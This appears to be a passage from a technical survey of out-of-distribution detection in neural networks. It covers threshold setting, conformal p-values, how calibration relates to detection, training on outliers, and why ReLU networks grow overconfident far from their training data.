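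Setting a threshold on familiar data does not control how many OOD inputs pass it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reported that the 95% threshold let through only a small share of OOD images on all its test sets. The later test that let through half of the house-number images used the same method. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) write in *The Signal in the Noise* that ID data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but weighing false alarms against missed outliers requires OOD data.

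### From the network's own mistakes

A hospital that has no fracture films does have familiar films that the network got wrong. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed using such mistakes as stand-ins for outliers. One looks for the threshold that best separates the correct answers from the wrong ones and uses it to filter unfamiliar inputs. They measured separation by the detection error, which weights the two kinds of failure equally:

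detection error = ½ · (share of ID inputs rejected) + ½ · (share of OOD inputs accepted)

Correctly classified inputs stand in for ID inputs when the threshold is set, and misclassified inputs stand in for OOD inputs. Of the thresholds in the table above, 0.8 gives the lowest value for the invented films. It rejects 28% of the correctly classified films and accepts 43% of the misclassified ones.

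DeVries and Taylor tested this on three network architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with a mix of photographs from other datasets as the OOD set. They tried both ordinary confidence and a learned confidence, which is a second output trained to estimate whether the answer is right. The table compares the detection error at the best threshold for the real OOD images with the error at the threshold chosen using misclassified images.

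| Network | Softmax: real outliers | Softmax: mistakes | Learned: real outliers | Learned: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

For ordinary confidence, using the stand-ins made results at most 0.6 percentage points worse. The threshold chosen from mistakes was higher than the best OOD threshold in every test, so the filter rejected too many inputs.

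The threshold was higher because the mistakes in these data tended to have higher confidence than the outliers, and the method does not ensure that this holds for other data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network for *Wall Street Journal* text had an average confidence of 0.93 on weblogs. Where outliers score that high, mistakes may well score lower, and a threshold chosen from the mistakes would let most of the outliers through. Accurate networks also make few mistakes from which to choose a threshold. The three networks above had error rates of 3% to 5%, which leaves only a few hundred mistakes among 10,000 test images. At a similar error rate, a hospital with 1,000 labelled films might have only 40.

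*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to industrial arc welding, where a model predicts the quality of a weld. The threshold is the score that best separates correct from incorrect predictions on validation data. The system flags new welds whose scores fall on the side associated with incorrect predictions.

### From known outliers

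With a collection of real outliers, one can choose the threshold that best separates them from familiar inputs. DeVries and Taylor call this the best case. The threshold may work less well on later outliers that differ from those in the collection.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this effect with three datasets at a time. The first supplied the familiar images, the second supplied outliers for setting the threshold and any other parameters, and the third supplied different outliers for the test. They ran every method on all 308 compatible combinations. Each test had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

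A classifier trained to separate familiar images from the first set of outliers did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy was only 68% on outliers from the third dataset. Methods that could adapt more to the validation outliers generally lost more accuracy. A confidence threshold has only one adjustable number, so it is less prone to overfitting, but it can still be inaccurate. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, with an average accuracy below 80%.

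Newer detectors have more settings to tune. Many alter a network's internal activations before computing a score, for example by clipping unusually large values at a chosen cutoff. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the FPR95 of such detectors varied with the outliers used for tuning, enough to change which detector ranked first.

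They propose making the outliers from the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD for this network.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and pick the detector settings that work best on average.
4. Use these settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

The removed classes come from the same source as the others, so they serve as near-OOD inputs. Mondal and colleagues expect settings that work on these hard cases to work on easier ones too.

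For a detector with seven parameters on CIFAR-100, tuning on random noise gave an AUROC of 0.52 against handwritten digits, hardly better than guessing, while tuning on removed classes gave 0.79. The choice of tuning data can matter even for a detector with one parameter. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples needs only the number of neighbours to be set, and on CIFAR-10 the choice made almost no difference. But on ImageNet, with photographs of plants as the outliers, tuning on noise gave 0.64 and tuning on removed classes gave 0.86.

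Tuning the seven-parameter detector on held-out classes gave results from 3.4 points lower to 1.3 points higher than tuning it on the outliers that a standard benchmark supplies. The method requires a lot of training, since the CIFAR-10 experiments used 50 different splits of the classes. It also needs enough classes that some can be removed, so it could not be used for the two-class X-ray network, where removing one class would leave nothing to classify. Because Mondal and colleagues tuned for AUROC, the user still has to set the final cut-off.

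### Conformal p-values

The quantile threshold controls false alarms approximately. Conformal p-values turn this into a provable bound, even with a small sample. One sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes their scores. In the form that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give, a new input then receives

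p = (1 + number of calibration scores no higher than the new score) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few familiar inputs score as low as the new one; p is not the probability that the answer is right. The filter rejects the input if p ≤ α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate.

With 999 calibration films and α = 0.05, τ is in effect the 50th lowest calibration confidence. If 24 calibration films have a confidence no higher than a new film's, p = 25/1,000 = 0.025 and the filter rejects the new film. If 99 do, p = 100/1,000 = 0.10 and the new film passes.

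The proof that at most 5% of familiar films set off a false alarm takes three steps:

1. Suppose the new film comes from the same distribution as the calibration films. The network and the score were fixed beforehand, so nothing distinguishes the new score from the other 999, and every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely.
2. The new film's rank, counted from the lowest score, is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Without ties, p is this rank divided by 1,000.
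3. The filter rejects the film when its rank is 50 or less, which has a probability of 50/1,000 = 0.05.

Ties can only increase p, so they never add rejections. For other values of n and α, the probability of rejecting a familiar film is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number and divided by n + 1, which never exceeds α. The added 1 in the formula matters most in small samples. With 19 calibration films, a new familiar film has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all of them. If it does, the share of calibration films scoring at or below it is 0, but p is 0.05. With fewer than 19, p is always above 0.05, so the filter rejects nothing at α = 0.05.

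The proof does not require a calibrated or even an accurate network, and it applies to single networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks. But it does not cover OOD inputs. A filter that gave each film a random score would satisfy the same bound, rejecting 5% of familiar films but letting 95% of fractures pass. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, add that controlling false alarms often means catching fewer outliers, especially when the underlying score is weak.

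The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. Novello and colleagues use the known result that the false-alarm rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For 999 films and α = 0.05, this is Beta(50, 950), which has a mean of 5% and puts the rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With only 99 films, the range widens to about 1.7% to 10%. To check the theory, Novello and colleagues split more than 530,000 house-number images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the false-alarm rate of each on the remaining images. The rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

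A stricter cut-off on p can give users assurance about their own calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 999 films, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, τ moves from the 50th lowest calibration confidence to the 41st, so the filter rejects fewer familiar films but also fewer fractures. Bates and colleagues construct p-values for which this assurance holds at every α at once, so the user can choose α afterwards.

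### When familiar inputs change

The rest of the proof depends on its first step, which fails if new familiar films differ systematically from the calibration films, and then the bound no longer holds. A new X-ray machine could cause such a difference, and so could calibrating on the training films, because the network has already adapted to them.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on 96 combinations of models and datasets, covering images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training data with an intended false-alarm rate of 10% had an actual rate of 19.4%, and the ratio of actual to intended rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 between types of model. Detectors calibrated on held-out test data had a rate of 10.0%. These experiments used the distance to the nearest training examples as the score, so the ratio could be different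 for softmax confidence, but the first step of the proof fails for any score calibrated on training data.

Holding data out solves the problem at the start. It cannot deal with changes after deployment, when the only new data are unlabelled films that may include fractures. For this case Balachandran proposes setting the threshold on the incoming films themselves:

1. Estimate the largest plausible share of OOD inputs among recent films. Call it u.
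2. Set the threshold so that the filter rejects at most a share α(1 − u) of all recent films, less a margin for sampling error.

The second step works even if every rejected film is a familiar one. The filter rejects at most α(1 − u) of all films, and familiar films make up 1 − π of the total, where π is the true OOD share. The false-alarm rate on familiar films is therefore at most α(1 − u)/(1 − π), which cannot exceed α as long as u is at least π. With α = 0.10, u = 0.20 and π = 0.05, the filter rejects at most 8% of all films, and the false-alarm rate is at most 0.08/0.95 ≈ 8.4%.

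To estimate u, the method computes p-values against the old calibration data and counts how many exceed one half. About half should if all the films are familiar and nothing has changed, so a shortfall suggests outliers. In the 1,695 tests where drift had noticeably raised the false alarm rate, the correction always kept it below 10%, with an average of 4.2%. The filter caught a median of 67% of the outliers that a threshold set on correct, current ID data would have caught.

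Part of that loss is unavoidable for any method without labels. If the number of low-confidence films rises, either familiar films have changed or outliers have arrived that score like the least typical familiar films. No procedure can distinguish the two cases if their scores are distributed identically. Suppose that α = 0.10 and 5% of the films are such outliers. The low-scoring group then consists of these outliers and the lowest-scoring tenth of the familiar films, or 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of all films. Because the films might all be familiar, the filter may reject only 10% of them. It cannot tell which films in the group are outliers, so it can be sure of catching only 10/14.5, or 69%, of the outliers.

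The same problem affects the estimate of u, because without labels nobody can verify that u is at least π. Balachandran instead fixes u by policy, for instance by designing the filter for at most 20% outliers. The guarantee then holds for any π up to that limit, whatever the outliers look like.

Letting the filter learn from its own decisions is riskier. Balachandran also tested detectors that store the most unfamiliar-looking inputs as examples of outliers and compare later inputs with them. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar inputs, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

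### When outliers are rare

A filter with the correct false-alarm rate can still perform poorly because familiar inputs usually far outnumber unfamiliar ones. Suppose 10,000 films arrive and 1% are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID films and 60% of OOD films (an FPR95 of 60%, similar to values found in tests that separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones). The filter then rejects 495 ID films and 40 OOD films.

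| | ID films | OOD films | Total | OOD share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Rejected | 495 | 40 | 535 | 7.5% |
| Accepted | 9,405 | 60 | 9,465 | 0.63% |

The radiologist looks at 535 films to find 40 fractures, and the OOD share among the answered films falls only from 1% to 0.63%. The filter multiplies the odds that an accepted film is OOD by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, regardless of the starting odds. The OOD share among the rejected films depends heavily on how common OOD films are. If 10% of all films were OOD, 47% of the rejected films would be OOD instead of 7.5%. With 1% OOD, even a score that caught all 100 fractures would leave 495 false alarms among 595 rejections.

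Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the share of familiar inputs among the rejected ones, when following up each rejection requires substantial resources. In the example this share is 92.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard method for keeping it no higher than a target q. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this keeps the share no higher than q on average, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

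Here the procedure would probably reject nothing. With 999 calibration films, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so with m = 10,000 and q = 10% the procedure needs at least 100 films that score below every calibration film. About 10 familiar films would do so by chance, so about 90 of the 100 fractures would have to as well. The filter in the example catches only 40 at a much looser threshold. A larger calibration set would allow smaller p-values but would not lower the fractures' scores.

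By Chow's costs, the original filter is worth having if a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error. Its 535 rejections are then as bad as 53.5 errors, and they would prevent about 270. Only 40 of those are errors on fractures, too few to justify the filter on their own. The other 230 or so are ordinary mistakes on the 495 familiar films that the filter rejects. Those films are the ones with the lowest confidence, and in the invented data the network was wrong on 47% of such films.

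## What calibration adds to the filter

Calibration makes a confidence threshold easier to interpret on in-distribution (ID) inputs, but it does not limit how confident a network can be about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Developers measure calibration on ID data alone, so OOD confidences can take any value without changing the calibration measurement.

Suppose networks A and B give identical outputs on every cardiomegaly and pneumothorax film. On fracture films, A always outputs (0.5, 0.5) and B always outputs (0.99, 0.01). The two networks have the same ECE, and temperature scaling chooses the same T for both. But with τ at 0.75, A's filter rejects every fracture film and B's accepts every one.

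The example assumes that no familiar film looks like a fracture film. If a few do, calibration slightly constrains the network's outputs on such films. Changing the outputs for a share s of the familiar films can change the binned ECE by at most 2s, because each film contributes at most 1/n to the bin it leaves and 1/n to the bin it enters. If one familiar film in a thousand looks like a fracture film, changing the outputs for those films can change the ECE by at most 0.2 percentage points.

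Ordinary training leaves the same gap. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2020) suggested that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images because the training loss concerns only the probability of each label given the input. Where training inputs are very rare, almost nothing controls that probability.

The effect on a working filter depends on how many OOD inputs arrive. Suppose a calibrated network's threshold accepts 90% of ID inputs, on which its answers are 99% accurate, and also accepts 30% of OOD inputs, on which every answer is wrong. If a share π of the stream is OOD, then

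accuracy of the answers = 0.99 · 0.9(1 − π) / (0.9(1 − π) + 0.3π)

| OOD share of the stream | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 74.3% |

The network is equally well calibrated on ID data in all four rows. With half the stream OOD, the accepted ID inputs still have an average confidence of about 0.99, but a quarter of all answers are wrong. Better ID calibration would not fix this. If the filter accepted 3% of OOD inputs instead of 30%, accuracy would rise to 96%.

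### What a temperature can change

Calibration might still help if the adjustment happened to lower OOD confidences more than ID ones. For a single network with two classes, temperature scaling cannot separate the two groups any better. If d is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

For any positive T, this increases with d, so the film with the larger difference has the higher confidence at every temperature. The AUROC and FPR95 therefore stay the same.

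If τ stays fixed, scaling with a temperature of T = 2 has the same effect on the filter as raising the threshold. A scaled confidence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and undoing the scaling squares the odds, giving 9 to 1, or 0.90. Applying τ = 0.75 after scaling therefore rejects exactly the same films as applying τ = 0.90 to the original confidences. The filter accepts fewer fractures than before, which can look like an improvement from calibration, but it also accepts fewer familiar films.

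With three or more classes, a temperature can change the order. The table gives the confidences for two inputs.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (15, 14, 0) | 0.731 | 0.470 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.379 |

At T = 1, the confidence depends mostly on the lead of the largest logit over its nearest rival, which is 1 for the upper input and 2 for the lower. At high temperatures all the classes matter, and the confidence is approximately

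1/K + (maxₖ zₖ − z̄) / (K·T)

where z̄ is the average logit. The largest logit exceeds the average by 5.3 for the upper input and by 1.3 for the lower, so the order reverses. Here this happens at T ≈ 1.44.

The reversal helps if the upper input is a familiar image that resembles two known classes and the lower one is an outlier, because the higher temperature then ranks them correctly. It does harm if the upper input is the outlier and the lower one is familiar. Fitting T on ID data does not take this ranking into account. The temperature in ODIN is instead meant to separate ID from OOD scores, and a value that does this well may leave the probabilities badly calibrated.

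Ensembles are an exception to the two-class result if each member's logits are scaled before the members' confidences are averaged. Suppose two members give one film confidences of 0.99 and 0.60 in the same class, and both give another film 0.80. The averages are 0.795 and 0.80. With T = 2 for each member, the averages become 0.730 and 0.667, which reverses the order. Scaling the ensemble's averaged prediction instead would preserve the order.

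A more practical use of temperature scaling is to spread out scores that are crowded near 1. Two inputs with logit differences of 8 and 6 have confidences of 0.9997 and 0.9975. Someone choosing among round thresholds such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 would accept both. At T = 4 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.82, and a threshold of 0.85 separates them. A threshold of 0.999 on the original scores would have done the same, so temperature scaling only makes the threshold more convenient to choose.

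Calibration matters more when τ comes from a cost or a tolerated error rate, because the confidence then has to serve as a probability.

### Experiments on calibration and detection

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, included temperature scaling in a large comparison of detectors. One of their networks used hospital records from the eICU database of nearly 55,000 patients to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die. They created OOD inputs by multiplying a single variable in real records by 10, 100 or 1,000. They also trained image classifiers and tested them on other image datasets and on images with one input value multiplied by 10.

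The table shows some of their results for residual networks, with confidence as the score.

| Training data | OOD inputs | ECE before and after scaling | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (2 classes) | One variable × 10 | 1.81%, 1.17% | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| eICU (2 classes) | One variable × 1,000 | 1.81%, 1.17% | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other image datasets | 4.47%, 1.28% | 0.884 | 0.883 |
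| CIFAR-10 | One input value × 10 | 4.47%, 1.28% | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | Other image datasets | 13.33%, 4.39% | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| MNIST | Other image datasets | 0.38%, 0.31% | 0.983 | 0.948 |

On the patient records, temperature scaling reduced the ECE by about a third but did not change the AUROC, which it cannot change when there are only two classes. For the most extreme records, the AUROC was far below 0.5 both before and after scaling, which means that the network was usually more confident about a record with an absurd value than about a real one.

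On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed about two thirds of the calibration error but changed the AUROC against other image datasets by half a point or less. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that it improved the AUROC by at most 1% across all their experiments. Some of their image results don't fit that conclusion, including a gain of 5.1 points on the altered CIFAR-10 images and a loss of 3.5 points on MNIST.

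The MNIST loss is surprising because the scaling barely changed the ECE. Rounding may partly explain it. In standard 32-bit floating point, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by more than about 17, so many inputs can tie, and a higher temperature breaks the ties. In any case, the changes went in both directions, and their size did not match the improvement in calibration.

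They allow that better calibration may help detection for some architectures, but they know of no general proof.

Temperature scaling leaves the network's weights alone, so one might expect more from a method that builds calibration into training. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, tested this with single networks and with Bayesian networks trained by variational inference. They added a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss, a weighted version of

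√[ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) κ(rᵢ, rⱼ) ]

Here rᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and κ is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and smaller when they differ. The penalty is large when predictions with similar confidences tend to be overconfident together or underconfident together, for example when most predictions near 0.9 are wrong. Unlike the binned ECE, it changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. They chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest ECE on validation data without reducing accuracy by more than 1.5%.

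The ID data were CIFAR-100 images, and the OOD data were resized photographs from Tiny ImageNet. At test time, the Bayesian networks averaged the predictions of 20 weight samples. To measure detection, Huang and colleagues compared the distribution of confidences on ID images with that on OOD images and computed

detection probability = ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The result is the best accuracy that any rule based on confidence could achieve with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

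The penalty lowered the ECE by more than 20% for the single network and by 50% for the Bayesian one, but it did not help detection. Across different penalty strengths, the detection probability did not reliably rise as the ECE fell, most clearly for the Bayesian network. Even without the penalty, the Bayesian network detected OOD images better than the single one, although its confidences on them were spread almost evenly over the whole range.

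These results go further than those for temperature scaling, because retraining could have changed the order of the scores, yet it brought no benefit. However, they come mainly from one pair of datasets. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports the same experiment and conclusion, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs with a right answer

Under covariate shift, the network can be right about an unfamiliar input, so one can ask whether its confidence matches its accuracy there. Li and Hoiem studied this case and deliberately left out images that belong to none of the classes, such as a pizza shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In three of their four tasks, they divided a dataset so that the unfamiliar images had known labels but a new appearance:

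- **Gender:** training on faces aged 18 to 59, testing on younger and older ones.
- **Cats and dogs:** training on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, testing on 5 and 3 others.
- **Animals:** training on some species of mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians, testing on other species from the same groups.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for single networks and ensembles of ten, each with and without a temperature fitted on familiar images.

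| Method | Gender: familiar | Gender: unfamiliar | Pets: familiar | Pets: unfamiliar | Animals: familiar | Animals: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.3% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 18.7% |
| Single, scaled | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| Ensemble | 0.3% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Ensemble, scaled | 0.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 8.0% |

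Temperature scaling reduced the error on unfamiliar images in the first three tasks, by 20% to 37% for single networks. The scaled ensembles did best on unfamiliar images in all three. In the fourth task, which used photographs of the same objects from two similar collections, the networks were already well calibrated and scaling made almost no difference.

But good calibration on familiar images did not ensure good calibration on unfamiliar ones. The scaled single network had an ECE of 0.4% on familiar faces and 8.7% on unfamiliar ones. In all three tasks, the fitted temperature was too low for the unfamiliar images. A higher temperature would generally have improved their probabilities while making those for familiar images only slightly worse. Benchmarks that corrupt images by increasing degrees show a similar limit.

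Li and Hoiem also tried to make the temperature depend on the input:

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ · novelty(x)

The novelty score came from ODIN, and the method was meant to lower confidence more for images that looked unfamiliar. When they chose T₀ and T₁ on familiar validation images, T₁ was usually zero, and the method did no better than a single temperature. They then refitted the method on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar faces. Its loss was 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature and 0.313 for a calibrated ensemble fitted on the same mix. The novelty score evidently held useful information, but they could not tell from familiar images alone how much weight to give it. They recommend collecting a small validation set from a different source.

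These experiments do not measure how well a filter detects out-of-distribution inputs. An ensemble that lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 on unfamiliar dog breeds may be better calibrated because it is right 80% of the time, but a filter that rejects these images discards mostly correct answers. The results support using calibrated ensembles when a new kind of input still has a right answer, as with a film from a new X-ray machine, but they do not show that calibration helps to reject inputs that have none, such as fractures.

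### Training for low confidence on outliers

Some papers use "calibrated" differently. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier's confidence well calibrated if it is low whenever the input is OOD or the answer is wrong. Such a classifier separates ID from OOD inputs by definition, but one with a low ECE need not. So when a paper reports that calibration improves OOD detection, readers have to check which property it measured.

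Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, pursued low confidence on outliers directly. They gave the network outliers during training and minimised

E_ID[−log p(y | x)] + β · E_OOD[KL(U ‖ p(· | x))]

The expression on the left is the ordinary training loss on labelled ID inputs. The one on the right penalises the distance between the prediction for an outlier and U, the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty. With two classes, the unweighted penalty is 0 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5), 0.51 for (0.9, 0.1) and 1.61 for (0.99, 0.01), so training most strongly discourages the most confident predictions on outliers.

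The table shows the effect of this on a 13-layer network with confidence as the score. In each half of the table, the first OOD dataset was the only OOD dataset used in training.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, ordinary loss | AUROC, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10, used in training | 0.626 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet, new | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes, new | 0.618 | 1.000 |
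| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, used in training | 0.466 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, new | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes, new | 0.407 | 0.348 |

When the ID data were house numbers, training with CIFAR-10 outliers also helped the network detect kinds of photographs it had never seen. When CIFAR-10 was the ID data and house numbers were the outliers, training solved the problem of detecting house numbers but made photographic outliers harder to detect. Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers did not cover the other outliers well enough. With the penalty, classification accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

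The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was an unusually poor starting point. Its AUROC on scenes was 0.41, while Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 0.95 on photographs of scenes with a different network. The size of the gains may therefore not be typical, but the failure to generalise from house numbers to photographs does not depend on the starting point.

A small experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the choice of outliers matters. They trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, along with 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over a square 100 units wide, the network stayed overconfident in areas close to the clusters. When they drew the same number from a square 40 units wide, its confidence was low everywhere outside the clusters, even where there were no outliers. Outliers near the familiar data therefore helped more than distant ones. Covering the space of all possible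 images with distant outliers would also take an impractical number of them.

They therefore trained a second network, called a generator, to produce outliers near the edge of the training data. Its loss rewarded images that the classifier found uncertain but that still resembled real training images. The two networks trained in turn, so each could adapt to the other, and the method needed no real outliers. At a threshold accepting 95% of ID images, the share of scene photographs that passed fell from 53.7% to 1.1% for the house-number classifier, but only from 86.0% to 60.9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

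Outlier exposure replaces the generated images with a large, varied collection of real ones that does not overlap with the test outliers. Hendrycks and others introduced the method, and *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) notes that it detected OOD inputs better than training with a generator. The method still depends on the collection, and it can do harm when an input is merely ambiguous.

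Papadopoulos and colleagues combined both meanings of calibration in one loss:

ordinary loss + λ₁(A − average ID confidence)² + λ₂ Σ_outliers Σₖ |1/K − pₖ|

The number A is the network's accuracy on its training data, which they measure after ordinary training and before fine-tuning with the full loss. The λ₁ term pulls the average confidence on ID inputs towards A, and the λ₂ term pulls every class probability on outliers towards 1/K. They report better detection than outlier exposure alone on both images and text.

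The λ₁ part is a weak form of ID calibration. It matches only the average confidence to accuracy, so confidences that are too high for some inputs can cancel those that are too low for others. It also uses training accuracy, which is often higher than accuracy on new data, so a network that satisfies it exactly can still be overconfident on new inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of calibration on the same networks. After the experiment with the calibration penalty, they fine-tuned the networks on 6,000 Tiny ImageNet images with a loss that treats each outlier as if it carried every label at once. For one outlier, this loss is

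−Σₖ log pₖ = K · [KL(U ‖ p) + log K]

It is the same penalty Lee and colleagues used, apart from a constant and a factor of K. The detection probability rose to nearly 1 for single and Bayesian networks, with or without the calibration penalty. However, the test outliers were other images from Tiny ImageNet, so this is close to the best case, where the developer already knows what kind of outlier will arrive.

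Strengthening the outlier loss improved detection but tended to lower accuracy on familiar images, and it could make the networks underconfident on them, which is itself a calibration error. To limit these effects, Huang and colleagues added a small network that rejects inputs whose confidence is likely to be unreliable. It uses the confidence and four measures of how unusual the input's features are, including the distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Compared with an ordinary single network, the full system had 25% higher accuracy on the inputs it did not reject, 20% lower ECE and a 50% higher detection probability, but it rejected about half of all familiar images.

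## Mathematical results on confidence far from the training data

Calibration on familiar inputs does not determine a network's confidence on unfamiliar ones. For inputs extremely far from the training data, researchers can derive the confidence from the network's architecture. In the most common kind of network, confidence tends to 1 with distance, so a confidence filter accepts the inputs furthest from the training data.

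### Why ReLU networks become certain

Most of the image classifiers described so far use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with or without max or average pooling.

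One input dimension is enough to see the effect. Suppose the training examples of two classes lie near x = −1 and x = 1, and the logit of the second class exceeds that of the first by 2x. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|))

which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. The network has seen nothing near 5, yet it is far more confident there than on its own training examples. Any threshold that accepts the examples at x = 1 also accepts every point further out.

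The general proof has three steps:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The units have finitely many on–off patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
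2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line. It cannot leave a convex region and come back later, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is αsₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α. The softmax probability of that class therefore tends to 1.

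The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have linear functions that are identical apart from the constant in any region. A network can violate this assumption. If the logit gap in the example were max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1, it would level off at 1 beyond x = 1, and the confidence would never exceed 0.73. Hein and colleagues find such a coincidence hard to imagine in a normally trained network and know of no way to enforce it during training.

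Temperature scaling does not stop confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. With T = 10, the gap in the example shrinks from 2x to 0.2x. The confidence at x = 5 drops to 0.73, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 50. Scaling only changes how far out a given confidence occurs, and it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, from 0.88 to 0.55 at x = 1.

The problem comes from the architecture, and other classifiers do not have it. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial-basis networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the N training examples x₁ to x_N:

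zₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Their second theorem states how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |wⱼₗ − wₖₗ| over all pairs of classes j and k. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

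r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.5. Beyond that distance, the confidence is at most 0.51, so any reasonable threshold rejects the input. DUQ also uses radial basis functions, but it measures the distance from an input's features to the class centres. The guarantee therefore applies to DUQ only if inputs far from the training data also have features far from those centres.

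### Ensembles, dropout and other scores

An ensemble averages several ReLU networks, each with its own regions and slopes. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to such averages. They multiply a single feature of the input by a growing number and leave the others unchanged, as when someone enters one laboratory value in the wrong unit. Their theorem covers single networks, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, combined with any of four scores:

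- the confidence;
- the variance of the class probabilities between members, averaged over classes;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction;
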